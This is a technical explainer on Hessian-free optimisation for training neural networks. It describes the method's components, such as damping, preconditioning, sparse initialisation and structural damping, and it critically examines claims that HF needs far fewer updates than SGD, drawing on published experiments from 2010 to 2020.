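Martens and Sutskever recommend first multiplying the old solution by a factor slightly below 1, such as 0.95. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) compare reusing the shrunken solution to momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous weight change to the next one. If CG ran for only one step, HF would be equivalent to Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a form of momentum, except that HF would compute its step size from the curvature.

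### Backtracking and line search

Every CG step lowers the value of the quadratic model, but the loss may start to rise partway through a CG run. HF therefore saves the solution at steps 1.3, 1.3², 1.3³ and so on, rounded up. This gives steps 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and so on, or about 20 saved solutions in a run of 250 steps. When CG ends, HF computes the loss for the last saved solution, then moves back to the previous one as long as that has a lower loss.

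The next CG run starts from the previous run's final solution, even if HF used an earlier one as the update. Martens found that this worked best. He thinks it probably works because the next run uses different data and possibly a larger λ, so it corrects any directions that the previous run followed too far.

A line search then checks the length of the chosen update. It multiplies p by a number α, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor until

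L(w + αp) ≤ L(w) + cα·gᵀp,

where c is a small constant such as 0.01. For a downhill update gᵀp is negative, so with this c the loss must fall by at least 1% of what the slope alone would predict.

Martens and Sutskever call the line search a last line of defence, because it shortens the move equally in every direction. In the valley example, halving the undamped update gives (0.50, 0.50), which is 12.6 above the minimum. Damping with λ = 1 moves just as far along the valley but ends only 0.13 above the minimum. If the line search often has to reduce α, Martens and Sutskever advise looking for the cause in the damping or the amount of data.

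### Preconditioning

A preconditioner changes CG's variables so that the curvatures become more alike, as replacing x2 with y did for the valley. The new variables are Cx for some matrix C, but CG only needs P = CᵀC. In each step, it solves Pz = r, where r is the residual, and uses z in place of r to choose the next direction. If P is diagonal, solving for z takes one division per weight.

Martens used

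P = [diag(Σ_i ∇L_i ⊙ ∇L_i) + λI]^0.75,

where ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on training case i. The sum adds up the squared slopes for each weight, so weights to which the loss is very sensitive get large entries. These sums form the diagonal of a matrix called the empirical Fisher, which resembles G in some ways. The diagonal of G would be a more natural choice, but the obvious way to compute it takes about as much work as one backward pass per output, and the MNIST autoencoder has 784 outputs. The squared slopes are available almost for free when HF computes the gradient. Martens also tried the Fisher matrix as a full replacement for G, and HF then made no significant progress on the autoencoders. So it seems to be good enough for rescaling the weights but not for modelling the loss.

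The exponent makes the rescaling gentler. On the valley, the ideal P has diagonal entries 1 and 100. Raising them to the power 0.75 gives 1 and 31.6, which leaves rescaled curvatures of 1 and about 3.2. Gentler rescaling is useful because preconditioning changes the order in which CG deals with the directions. A run that stops early may then reach very flat directions that it would not have reached otherwise, and Martens and Sutskever found that some of these are highly untrustworthy in neural networks.

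### Which data to use

Computing hundreds of curvature-vector products on the whole training set would take too long, so HF computes them on a mini-batch. Martens used 7,500 of the 60,000 MNIST images, and about 5,000 images for each of two other autoencoders. He found that very small samples contain too little information about curvature to give a good update. The best size seemed to grow during training but did not depend on the size of the full dataset.

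The mini-batch stays the same throughout a CG run because a new sample would change the matrix, and the directions in CG stay conjugate only if the matrix is fixed. Martens and Sutskever tried changing the sample during a run and found that CG sometimes diverged. A fixed sample also lets the program store the network's activations once and reuse them for every matrix-vector product.

The gradient, however, came from the whole training set. HF needs only one gradient per update, and for MNIST a full gradient takes as much work as eight gradients on the mini-batch. This adds little to a CG run of up to 250 matrix-vector products, and it gives CG a much more accurate gradient.

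Martens and Sutskever later pointed out a risk in using more data for the gradient than for the curvature. Suppose a pixel near the edge is blank in every image of the mini-batch used for the curvature, but not in every training image. The weights from that pixel then have a slope in the full gradient but no curvature in G, so only λ limits how far they move. This cannot happen when the gradient and curvature come from the same cases. With squared error, for example, the quadratic model then never predicts a loss below zero. They still think a larger sample for the gradient is often worthwhile, particularly late in training, when noise in the gradient is usually what slows progress.

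An update can also overfit its mini-batch. CG may run for hundreds of steps on the same sample and find directions that have little curvature on those 7,500 images but much more on the rest. A long move in such a direction raises the loss on the rest of the data, even if the quadratic model matches the sample's loss exactly. SGD also fits each update to a small sample, but its updates are small and the next one uses different data.

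The simplest remedy is a larger mini-batch, though the problem worsens as training proceeds, so the mini-batch may have to keep growing. Martens and Sutskever also recommend running fewer CG steps, computing the gradient on more data, or gradually reducing α. Damping helps in practice, but it guarantees less here than it does against errors in the quadratic approximation. Damping can always shorten an update enough for the approximation to be accurate, but if the gradient comes from a sample, even a tiny update can raise the loss on the full training set.

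Starting from the previous solution also seems to help, possibly because a direction can build up over many updates only if it keeps working on new mini-batches. Martens and Sutskever describe a version of HF that relies more on this, with only 25 to 50 CG steps per update and smaller mini-batches used to compute both the gradient and the curvature. In *Second-order Optimization for Neural Networks*, Martens (2016) still considered it perhaps the most efficient version, and the hardest to use.

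### Sparse initialisation

HF also depends on where training starts. Martens found that CG needed fewer steps when he chose the random starting weights carefully. The best scheme he found was his own, sparse initialisation, in which each unit receives non-zero weights from only 15 units in the layer below. Sutskever and colleagues draw these weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and set the biases, the constants added to each unit's input, to zero. For tanh units, they multiply the weights by 0.25 and set the biases to 0.5.

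The scheme keeps units from saturating and from being too similar. The autoencoders used sigmoid units, which squash their total input into the range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid unit saturates when its total input is far from zero, meaning that its output barely changes when the input does. If a unit received 1,000 inputs of about 0.5 through weights of this size, its total input would typically be about 16 in magnitude, enough to saturate it. Much smaller weights would prevent saturation, but every unit would then compute a weak mixture of the whole layer below, and the units would be hard to tell apart. With 15 inputs, the total is typically about 2 in magnitude, and each unit responds to a different small group of inputs. This makes the nearly identical units that slow gradient descent less likely at the start of training.

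The scale of the starting weights matters. When Sutskever and colleagues trained an autoencoder using SGD with momentum, the training error was 0.074 with the standard scale, 0.083 with weights twice as large and 16 with weights half as large. The initialisation scheme therefore probably contributed, along with the optimiser, to HF's success from random starting weights in 2010.

### Structural damping for recurrent networks

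A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At every time step, it uses the same weights to recompute its hidden state, a vector of activations, from the new input and the previous state. Small changes to these weights can therefore have very large effects. For example, if a single unit multiplies its state by a weight w at each step and w = 1, the state is the same after 100 steps. If w rises by 5%, the state grows about 131-fold, while the linear approximation behind G predicts only a sixfold increase.

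Martens and Sutskever (2011), in *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, found that ordinary damping worked badly on the hardest tasks. The quadratic model quickly became inaccurate, so the adjustment rule raised the damping strength, λ. This restricted movement in useful low-curvature directions as well as in the dangerous ones. Training then tended to produce a network that carried almost no information across long time spans.

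Their solution, structural damping, also penalises changes in the hidden states. The full penalty is

λ(½‖p‖² + μS(p)), with S(p) = D(h(w + p); h(w)),

where h stands for all the hidden states, D measures the distance between the new states and the old ones, and μ sets the strength of the new term. CG can only minimise a quadratic, so HF approximates S(p) by ½pᵀG_S p, where G_S is the Gauss-Newton matrix of S. This approximation has no linear term because S is smallest at p = 0, so the penalty restrains the update without pushing it in any direction. The damped curvature matrix becomes

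G + λI + λμG_S.

For the single unit, starting from a state of 1, the final state changes 100 times as fast as w. If D is half the squared distance, counting only the final state, and μ is 1/30, the new term adds about 333 times as much curvature along w as ordinary damping does. It adds almost no penalty to directions that barely affect the hidden states, so λ can stay small.

Structural damping adds little work, because a product with G already computes how the hidden states change along v. The pseudo-code in the supplement to *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization* implements it in one line, which adds λμ(1 + h) ⊙ (1 − h) ⊙ R{t} to the backward pass at each time step. Here t is the total input to the hidden units and h = tanh(t). For synthetic memory tasks, the supplement gives μ = 1/30, a starting λ of 0.1 and a limit of 300 CG steps. For a music dataset, λ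 started at 100 and μ was 0.1. Martens and Sutskever left out the preconditioner, which brought no substantial benefit. They suggest this is probably because every weight acts at every time step, so the weights do not differ in scale as they do between the layers of a deep network.

Structural damping relies on the same linear approximation whose failures it is meant to prevent. Martens and Sutskever argue that the approximation may get the overall size of a change roughly right even if it gets the details wrong, and that averaging over many sequences should help. A large predicted change is also reason enough to distrust an update. In the single-unit example, a predicted sixfold increase is already a warning, even though the true increase is 131-fold. But the penalty can miss a large change that the linear approximation predicts to be small. With structural damping, HF learned tasks that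 required memory over 100 or more time steps, though Sutskever and colleagues later judged that its benefits were mostly limited to such extreme cases.

### One complete update

For the MNIST autoencoder, one update combines these parts in the following order:

1. Compute the gradient g on all 60,000 images, along with the squared slopes for the preconditioner.
2. Draw a mini-batch of 7,500 images, run the network on them and store the activations.
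3. Take the current λ, define the product Av = Gv + λv on the mini-batch, and form P.
4. Set the starting point of CG to the final solution of the previous run, multiplied by 0.95 in the later version.
5. Run CG, with one product and one division by P in each step, and save the solutions at steps 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and so on.
6. Stop when the relative progress over the last k steps falls below kε, or after 250 steps.
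7. Compare the actual loss at the saved solutions, working backwards from the last, and choose p.
8. Compute ρ for this p and adjust λ for the next update.
9. Reduce α from 1 if the line search requires it, and replace w with w + αp.

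## Where does the claim of far fewer updates come from?

The claim first appeared as a passing remark in a 2010 paper by Martens. Explaining why it is practical for HF to compute each gradient on the whole training set, he wrote that SGD performs tens of thousands of updates, whereas the number for HF "rarely exceeds 200". He was describing his experience, and no table or plot in the paper counts updates. The experiments instead tested whether HF could fit deep autoencoders better than the standard method of the time, which relied on pre-training.

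### Three autoencoders

Martens took three tasks from Hinton and Salakhutdinov and kept their networks, loss functions and division into training and test images. In each network, the decoder mirrors the encoder. The tasks use the MNIST digits, CURVES (synthetic pictures of curves) and FACES (small greyscale photographs of faces).

| Task | Training images | Images per curvature mini-batch | Encoder layers | Weights in the whole network |
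|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURVES | 20,000 | 5,000 | 784-400-200-100-50-25-6 | 0.84 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7,500 | 784-1000-500-250-30 | 2.8 million |
| FACES | 103,500 | 5,175 | 625-2000-1000-500-30 | 7.5 million |

The CURVES network is the smallest but the deepest, with 12 layers of weights compared with eight in the other two. Martens says in his thesis that he used the same HF settings for all three tasks.

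For the baseline, Martens re-implemented Hinton and Salakhutdinov's procedure, starting from their code. The procedure is pre-training followed by nonlinear CG, which works directly on the loss. He ran it for many more passes through the data than they had, and for far longer than he ran HF. On CURVES and MNIST, this gave slightly lower errors than they had reported. On FACES, he could not reproduce their result because every network he pre-trained did very badly on new images even before nonlinear CG began, so he could only quote their published test error.

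The table below gives the training and test errors. Each is the sum of squared differences over an image's pixels, averaged over the images.

| Task and type of error | Pre-training, then nonlinear CG | Random weights, then HF | Pre-training, then HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURVES, training | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CURVES, test | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, training | 2.31 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| MNIST, test | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
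| MNIST with weight penalty, training | 2.07 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| MNIST with weight penalty, test | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |
| FACES, training | – | 55.4 | – |
| FACES, test | 124 | 139 | – |
| FACES with weight penalty, training | – | 60.6 | – |
| FACES with weight penalty, test | – | 122 | – |

The largest improvement was on CURVES, where HF, starting from random weights, reached a training error of 0.11, compared with 0.74 for the baseline. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error per pixel fell from about 0.03 to about 0.01. The test error fell from 0.82 to 0.20, so the fit was also better on new images.

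On MNIST, HF reduced the training error from 2.31 to 1.64, but its test error was at first slightly higher than the baseline's. HF was overfitting, that is, fitting details of the training images that do not recur in new ones, and it also overfitted on FACES. Martens stopped the runs on both tasks when overfitting began, then ran more experiments with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With the penalty, HF starting from random weights had a test error of 2.55 on MNIST, against 2.61 for the baseline. On FACES, its test error fell from 139 to 122, close to the 124 that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had reported.

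Early stopping makes the training errors for MNIST and FACES hard to interpret, because they partly reflect when Martens ended each run. When he let HF continue from random weights, the training error fell to 1.40 on MNIST and from 55.4 to 12.9 on FACES. A weight penalty normally makes the training data harder to fit, but it lowered the baseline's training error on MNIST from 2.31 to 2.07, probably because it delayed overfitting and so allowed a longer run. CURVES gives the cleanest comparison of how well the methods optimise, since no run there overfitted.

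### What Martens compared

The first two columns of results differ in both the starting weights and the optimiser, but the third column helps separate their effects. With pre-trained weights, replacing nonlinear CG with HF reduces the training error from 0.74 to 0.10 on CURVES and from 2.31 to 1.63 on MNIST. With HF, pre-training lowers the training error by only 0.01 on each task, excluding the runs with a penalty. So the better fit came almost entirely from HF. Martens found that pre-training still made HF faster, and on MNIST it also reduced the test error.

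The table has no results for a first-order method (one that uses only gradients) starting from random weights. The paper also doesn't report any run in which SGD trains a whole autoencoder, from either kind of starting point. Martens relied on the common experience that gradient descent makes very slow progress on deep networks. But he drew his random weights using his own sparse scheme, which earlier failed attempts could not have used, and SGD later did much better from well-chosen starting weights.

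Martens's one speed comparison plots the error on CURVES against time in seconds, including pre-training. He presents it as a demonstration that HF is efficient and says it is not a definitive performance analysis. In the thesis he gives running times of roughly 1 to 18 hours on a graphics processor, and says most of that time went on the final stages of training. None of these figures can be converted into a number of updates. He also does not say whether "rarely exceeds 200" covers the longer runs without early stopping.

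### Recurrent networks and long delays

A year later, Martens and Sutskever applied HF to recurrent networks. They chose tasks in which the correct output depends on a few inputs much earlier in the sequence. They cite evidence that first-order methods struggle with such tasks even when the gap is only ten time steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had used most of the tasks in 1997 to test long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with special units for holding information over time. Martens and Sutskever trained plain recurrent networks without such units on four kinds of task:

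- **Arithmetic.** The network reads a long list of random numbers, two of which carry a marker, and outputs their sum at the end. In other versions it outputs their product, or the exclusive-or of two marked bits.
- **Temporal order.** Two or three special symbols appear among irrelevant ones, and the network reports which came in what order.
- **Random permutation.** The last symbol of a sequence is the same as the first, and all the symbols in between are random. The network has to predict each next symbol, so only the last prediction can benefit from memory.
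- **Memorisation.** The network reads five bits, waits, and then reproduces them. A harder version uses ten numbers from 1 to 5, which amounts to more than 20 bits.

The exclusive-or version is harder than the sum because knowing only one of the two bits does not help predict the answer. The network therefore cannot find half of the solution first and then improve on it. In the random permutation task, the one prediction that requires memory contributes only a small part of the loss, so an optimiser may mainly improve the others.

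Martens and Sutskever set the sequence length, and with it the delay, to about 30, 50, 100 or 200 time steps. Each network had 100 hidden units and a little over 10,000 weights. According to the supplement, a run succeeded if the network got fewer than 1% of 10,000 test sequences wrong. A numerical answer counted as wrong if its error was above 0.04.

HF solved tasks with sequences as long as 200 steps. With ordinary damping, it was reliable on most tasks, though not on all of them at 100 steps and beyond. Structural damping, which adds a penalty on changes to the hidden states, made training somewhat faster and failures less frequent. It helped most with memorisation, where it seemed necessary for delays longer than 50 steps.

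Some runs on the harder tasks still failed, depending on the random starting weights. Martens and Sutskever report that these runs converged to a bad local minimum. They suspect that the initialisation caused this, and note that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had adjusted their initialisation by hand for individual problems.

### How many updates did the recurrent networks need?

Martens and Sutskever measured the work in mini-batches of 1,000 sequences rather than in updates, and counted a run as a failure once it had used more than 50,000 mini-batches. On most of the tasks, each gradient took ten mini-batches and each CG step took one. If every CG run had reached its limit of 300 steps, each update would have used 310 mini-batches, and 50,000 would have allowed about 161 updates. An average of 100 CG steps would have allowed about 455. A successful run therefore probably took a few hundred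 updates or fewer, which fits the 2010 remark. This is only an estimate, since shorter CG runs would have allowed more updates.

Martens and Sutskever did not run gradient descent on these tasks, so there is no matching count of its updates. They relied on published reports that it fails. Sutskever later suggested, in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), that earlier attempts to train recurrent networks had failed partly because the random initialisation was flawed. For LSTM, Martens and Sutskever referred readers to the 1997 results. They acknowledged that HF took considerably more total computation than training an LSTM with SGD on the same tasks, but argued that this was justified because a plain network has no units designed for memory.

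They did run SGD themselves in a second set of experiments, where the task was to predict the next time step in music, speech and videos of bouncing balls. HF trained a plain recurrent network with 300 hidden units, and SGD with momentum trained an LSTM with slightly more weights. The supplement gives the number of SGD updates directly. For HF, it gives the total number of sequences processed and the number used for each gradient. Every update needs a gradient, so dividing the total by the number per gradient gives the maximum number of HF updates.

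| Dataset and measure | HF, plain network | SGD, LSTM | HF updates, at most | SGD updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, test error | 22 | 35 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Music, test log-likelihood | −569 | −683 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Speech, test error | 22 | 41 | 150 | 100,000 |

The plain networks achieved better (higher) log-likelihoods on all three datasets, and Martens and Sutskever report that the LSTMs took at least as long to train. SGD made at least 17 times as many updates as HF on the music, 40 times as many on the bouncing balls and 667 times as many on the speech. If the totals for HF include the sequences used in curvature-vector products, the true ratios are much larger.

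These are the only figures in the two papers that compare HF and SGD, but they come from different kinds of network. The LSTMs also used the same learning rate, 0.001, on every dataset, and a different value might have worked better on some. Martens and Sutskever chose the numbers of updates in advance as training budgets, so an LSTM that stopped improving after 20,000 updates would still be listed with 100,000.

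### How the figure changed

Martens and Sutskever made the comparison broader in a textbook chapter on HF. The December 2012 text already says that SGD can need as many as 10⁵ to 10⁷ updates to approach a good solution, while HF usually needs around 10² to 10³. They say that the HF figure comes from their experience. As in 2010, the numbers are part of an argument for computing the gradient on more data than the curvature. The two figures are not quite alike, since the one for SGD is how high the number can go and the one for HF is what is usual.

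In a later version of the chapter, which cites work from 2015, Martens and Sutskever kept this passage and added a different estimate to the introduction. There they estimate that HF needs about 10² updates and SGD needs 10⁴ to 10⁵, which is 100 to 1,000 times as many. The older ranges allow anything from 100 to 100,000 times as many. They don't name the network, the mini-batch size or the error that both methods had to reach in either place, so readers can't tell which estimate is better.

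Martens repeated the narrower estimate in his 2016 thesis. He also advised readers to see the 2010 and 2011 experiments in the context of their time, when researchers believed that SGD could not train very deep networks from random weights. He still considered it an important finding that good second-order updates can make "a couple orders of magnitude more progress" than simple gradient descent steps. Neither of the original papers measured the progress of individual gradient descent steps, so this finding presumably rests on other runs or on failures others had reported.

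Martens made the claim most strongly in the abstract of a talk at Microsoft, *2nd-order Optimization for Neural Network Training*. He wrote that experiments show that HF "converges in orders of magnitude fewer iterations than SGD", but did not say which experiments. He added that HF suffers in practice because each update takes a lot of computation, and presented a newer method meant to avoid this problem.

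### Updates and passes through the data

If Martens's figure of 200 is right, HF needed only a few hundred updates to train a deep autoencoder from random weights to a lower training error than the best available method had reached. Even without a count for SGD, this suggests that getting from random weights to a good solution does not have to take tens of thousands of small updates.

The ratio between the two methods is harder to interpret, because the number of updates depends on how much data goes into each update. On MNIST, HF computed every gradient on all 60,000 images, so 200 updates required 200 passes through the training set for the gradients alone. SGD with mini-batches of 100 images would make 600 times as many updates in the same number of passes, simply because each gradient uses 600 times fewer images. A gap of two or three orders of magnitude, as in the chapter's introduction,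 could therefore appear even if the curvature information contributed nothing.

The curvature probably still helped. Gradient descent on the full training set would also make 200 updates in 200 passes, but it would probably end with a much higher error because it moves so slowly along shallow directions.

The recurrent networks raise the same issue. On the bouncing balls, SGD used 50 sequences per update and 5 million in total. HF had the better test error, but it processed 100 million sequences, 20 times as many. On the speech data, HF processed only 3 million sequences against 5 million for SGD, and its error was still about half as large. The amount of data cannot explain that advantage, although the difference between the networks might.

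A direct test would train the same network from the same random weights with both HF and gradient descent, use gradient batches of the same size, and count the updates each method takes to reach a given training error. It would also have to tune the learning rate and momentum of gradient descent carefully. Neither the 2010 paper nor the 2011 paper includes such a test.

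## Does the advantage survive against well-tuned SGD?

In 2013, Sutskever and colleagues used SGD to train the three autoencoders on which Martens had tested HF in 2010. They started from random weights, used Martens's sparse initialisation, and searched for good settings. With momentum, SGD reached lower training errors than Martens had reported for HF, but it still took hundreds of thousands of updates. This result undermined the claim that first-order methods fail on deep networks, but it did not settle how much of HF's advantage in number of updates was real.

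### Momentum

Momentum carries over part of the previous update to the next one, through a velocity v:

v ← γv − αg, then w ← w + v.

α is the learning rate, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much velocity carries over from one update to the next. If the gradient g stays the same for many updates, the velocity approaches −αg/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 eventually makes each move 100 times as long as it would be without momentum. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its contributions largely cancel.

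Momentum helps in a long valley, where the slope along the floor changes slowly and the slope across it keeps changing sign. On the valley q, momentum with α = 4/121 and γ = 81/121 reduces the error by a factor of 1,000 in 56 steps, while gradient descent takes 346 steps and CG takes two. With momentum, the number of steps grows roughly with √κ, as it does for CG in the worst case, rather than with κ, as it does for gradient descent.

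Nesterov's version computes the gradient at w + γv, the point that the velocity alone would reach. Sutskever and colleagues showed that on a quadratic this is equivalent to ordinary momentum with coefficient γ(1 − αc) in a direction of curvature c. On q with α = 0.01, the coefficient is 0.99γ along the valley and zero across it. The method therefore keeps its speed along the valley without oscillating across it, and it works with larger values of γ.

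Both techniques were decades old. Theory predicted that momentum would bring no lasting benefit once mini-batch gradient noise dominated, and interest in it had faded. Sutskever and colleagues argued that deep networks spend most of their training in an earlier phase, when the useful directions persist across many mini-batches.

### SGD on the three autoencoders

Each SGD run made 750,000 updates on mini-batches of 200 images, which is 2,500 passes through MNIST. The momentum coefficient γ started at 0.5 and rose every 250 updates until it reached a cap. Sutskever and colleagues tried caps of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, and kept the best of six learning rates for each cap. The table gives the lowest training error for each method.

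| Task | SGD, no momentum | SGD, ordinary momentum | SGD, Nesterov momentum | HF, 2010 | HF, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURVES | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
| MNIST | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| FACES | 36.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 7.5 |

Good starting weights explain part of the change since 2010. With them, SGD without momentum reached an error of 0.48 on CURVES, below the 0.74 that Martens had obtained from pre-training followed by nonlinear CG. Adding momentum cut SGD's error by a factor of six.

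The comparison with the 2010 version of HF slightly favours SGD, because Martens used a penalty on the weights and the SGD runs had none. (He also reported 12.9 for FACES, not 12.0.) The last column comes from a new version of HF that Sutskever and colleagues built to behave more like momentum, with short CG runs and small mini-batches for most of training. It did slightly better than SGD on all three tasks. On CURVES, though, its error was 0.087 before they reduced the weight penalty almost to zero and ran another 500,000 CG steps.

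Their notes on these runs allow a rough count of updates. On MNIST, the new HF took 375,000 CG steps at about 50 per update, so it made about 7,500 updates, a hundredth of SGD's total. On CURVES, it took 850,000 CG steps and probably made about 8,000 updates. HF therefore still made far fewer updates than SGD, though far more than the 200 that Martens had mentioned in 2010. These counts cover whole runs, so they don't show how many updates each method needed to reach the same error.

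The gap disappears if each CG step counts as one unit of work. On CURVES, HF took 850,000 CG steps, more than SGD's 750,000 gradients, and each CG step used more images. On MNIST, HF's curvature-vector products covered about 1.1 billion images, counting repeats, while the SGD gradients covered 150 million. Sutskever and colleagues warned that the amounts of computation were not comparable. They also suggested viewing HF as an unusual first-order method that builds quadratics so it can run CG on them.

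To see how much CG itself contributes, they took one damped quadratic from the middle of an HF run on CURVES and minimised it with both CG and Nesterov momentum. CG was considerably better, but the difference was not dramatic over the 120 or so steps that HF would typically run at that stage. They suggested that the update may leave the region where the quadratic is accurate before CG's theoretical advantage appears. A test on one quadratic is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the small differences in the table.

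For the last 1,000 updates of the SGD runs, Sutskever and colleagues lowered the momentum coefficient γ to 0.9, and the training error on MNIST fell from 1.20 to 0.73. Lowering it earlier, when progress seemed to have stopped, led to worse final errors. Their explanation, which they called speculative, is that high momentum had still been making progress along shallow directions while oscillation in the steep directions kept the loss high. If so, the success of momentum supports Martens's diagnosis of pathological curvature, even though it removes much of the case for Hessian-free optimisation.

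### The recurrent tasks

HF kept a clearer lead over SGD on recurrent networks. Sutskever and colleagues trained plain networks with 100 hidden units on four of the long-delay tasks that Martens and Sutskever used. Each SGD run made 50,000 updates on mini-batches of 100 sequences. The table shows each method's error at its best settings, averaged over four random starts. The error on the arithmetic tasks is the fraction of wrong answers. On the two memorisation tasks, it appears to be the number of wrong symbols, out of five in one task and ten in the other, since the values match what guessing would give.

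| Task and sequence length | Ignoring the inputs | SGD, no momentum | SGD, ordinary momentum | SGD, Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 80 steps | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.036 | 0.00025 |
| Multiplication, 80 steps | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.025 | 0.0013 |
| Five bits, 200 steps | 2.5 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Ten symbols, 80 steps | 8.0 | 5.37 | 0.0017 | 0.00005 |

Nesterov momentum almost eliminated the errors on three tasks, but not on the five-bit task with a delay of 200 steps. In his thesis, Sutskever presents this line of work as directly contradicting the belief that first-order methods cannot learn such long dependencies.

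Sutskever and colleagues had to choose the starting weights carefully. They scaled the recurrent weight matrix so that its largest eigenvalue had an absolute value of 1.1. If this value is below 1, the hidden state soon loses its information about early inputs, and if it is much larger than 1, the state becomes chaotic and the gradients explode. The scale of the input weights had to suit each task, and training on the multiplication task worked only after they subtracted the mean from the inputs. HF had worked without that step, and they judged HF's results moderately better and more robust.

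Martens and Sutskever's HF runs probably made about a hundredth as many updates as SGD, but each run could use up to 50 million sequences, compared with 5 million for SGD. HF's advantage in updates again came with much larger batches.

### Later counts of updates

Several groups then tried to make HF work with smaller samples. Kiros (2013), in *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization*, computed both the gradient and the curvature on mini-batches and fixed the number of CG steps in advance. Kiros also changed the damping parameter λ by only about 1% per update, because the usual factors of 2/3 and 3/2 made it oscillate when the samples were small.

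On the CURVES autoencoder, stochastic HF used 2,000 images and 25 CG steps per update and stopped improving after about 250 passes through the data, or 2,500 updates. On MNIST, it used 3,000 images and 50 CG steps per update and took about 2,000 updates. Its training errors were 0.089 on CURVES and 0.877 on MNIST, compared with 0.078 and 0.730 for Nesterov momentum in Sutskever's thesis. Stochastic HF therefore ended with slightly higher errors, but it made at most 1/300 as many updates if the Nesterov runs were as long as those in the 2013 paper.

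The two methods' workloads were closer this time. On CURVES, the curvature-vector products covered about 125 million images, against 150 million for an SGD run of 750,000 updates. On MNIST, they covered about 300 million. When Kiros used smaller batches and only five CG steps, the best training error on CURVES rose to 0.19, so the method needed a fair amount of computation per update.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization for Training Neural Networks*, split the weights into blocks and ran CG separately on each, ignoring the curvature that links weights in different blocks. For an autoencoder, the encoder was one block and the decoder the other. They compared this method with Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each weight's step using averages of its past gradients.

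Zhang and colleagues compared block-diagonal HF with Adam on the MNIST autoencoder, a three-layer LSTM that classified shrunken MNIST digits, and a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Block-diagonal HF needed about ten times fewer updates than Adam on the autoencoder, and far fewer on the LSTM. But they kept Adam at its default learning rate of 0.001 for every task and batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and often allows a higher learning rate, so tuning might have considerably reduced the number of updates Adam needed.

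Their comparison with ordinary HF is perhaps more informative. The block-diagonal version reached lower errors on all three tasks, even though it used less of the curvature matrix, and it worked better with small curvature mini-batches. With CG limited to between 30 and 100 steps, a simpler quadratic model that CG can minimise more fully may be more useful than a complete one that it can only partly minimise.

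Gargiani, Diehl and colleagues came closest to a comparison on equal terms in *On the Promise of the Stochastic Generalized Gauss-Newton Method for Training DNNs* (2020). They trained the same networks with SGD and a simple form of HF, using the same mini-batches of 1,000 images, and compared the results after equal time. The update counts below are approximate because they are derived from the number of passes through the data. Each row shows the setting with the best test accuracy.

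| Task and time | SGD updates | SGD test accuracy | Gauss-Newton updates | Gauss-Newton test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 seconds | 8,600 | 93.0% | 2,000 | 94.0% |
| FashionMNIST, 150 seconds | 2,800 | 88.5% | 300 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 seconds | 6,800 | 60.9% | 450 | 71.0% |

Both methods used the same batch size, so using more data per gradient cannot explain the difference in the number of updates. The difference was clearest on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where Gauss-Newton reached 87.8% test accuracy after about 300 updates and SGD reached only 86.7% after about 900. The advantage per update was therefore real, but much smaller than the factors of 100 to 1,000 claimed earlier.

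The baseline was still fairly weak. Gargiani and colleagues describe it as standard SGD and mention no momentum. They tried learning rates a factor of ten apart, so on CIFAR-10 they tested nothing between 0.1, which worked, and 1, which diverged. The MNIST network had only 20 units in each hidden layer. Using the same batch size for both methods probably helped Gauss-Newton too, since first-order methods tend to work best with small mini-batches, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

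### Less time

Fewer updates save time only if each update does not take proportionately longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an HF update took five to ten times as long as an Adam update, so a run with a tenth as many updates would take between half and all of Adam's time. On FashionMNIST, Gauss-Newton needed fewer updates but did worse in the same amount of time. On CIFAR-10, it did better than SGD, but only with enough CG steps per update. After 650 seconds, its accuracy ranged from 44.9% with two CG steps to 64.7% with ten, compared with 63.1% for SGD.

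Vinyals and Povey (2012), in *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning*, found a way to get more from each set of curvature-vector products. Their method stores a basis for the Krylov subspace, adds the previous update, and searches the resulting space for the lowest point of the actual loss on a separate sample, whereas CG takes the lowest point of the damped quadratic in the Krylov subspace. This subspace is the same for every value of λ, so their method needs no damping rule. It has to store one vector per dimension, which takes about 220 megabytes for the MNIST autoencoder with 20 dimensions.

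On six tasks, Krylov subspace descent took 20% to 70% as long as HF. Its training errors were slightly higher on the two autoencoders and lower on a speech task. This suggests that the curvature matrix was useful mainly for finding a good set of directions, and that finding the precise minimum of the quadratic mattered less. The comparison provides little evidence about SGD. Vinyals and Povey gave no figures for it and reported only that it did worse than L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients.

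HF had its clearest success against SGD in speech recognition. At IBM, Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau used it for sequence training, which trains a network to reduce errors over whole utterances rather than to classify each short slice of sound separately. Their 2012 paper, *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models*, describes running HF across many machines on 50 hours of broadcast news. HF was 5.5 times faster than SGD, and its word error rate was 4.4% lower in relative terms.

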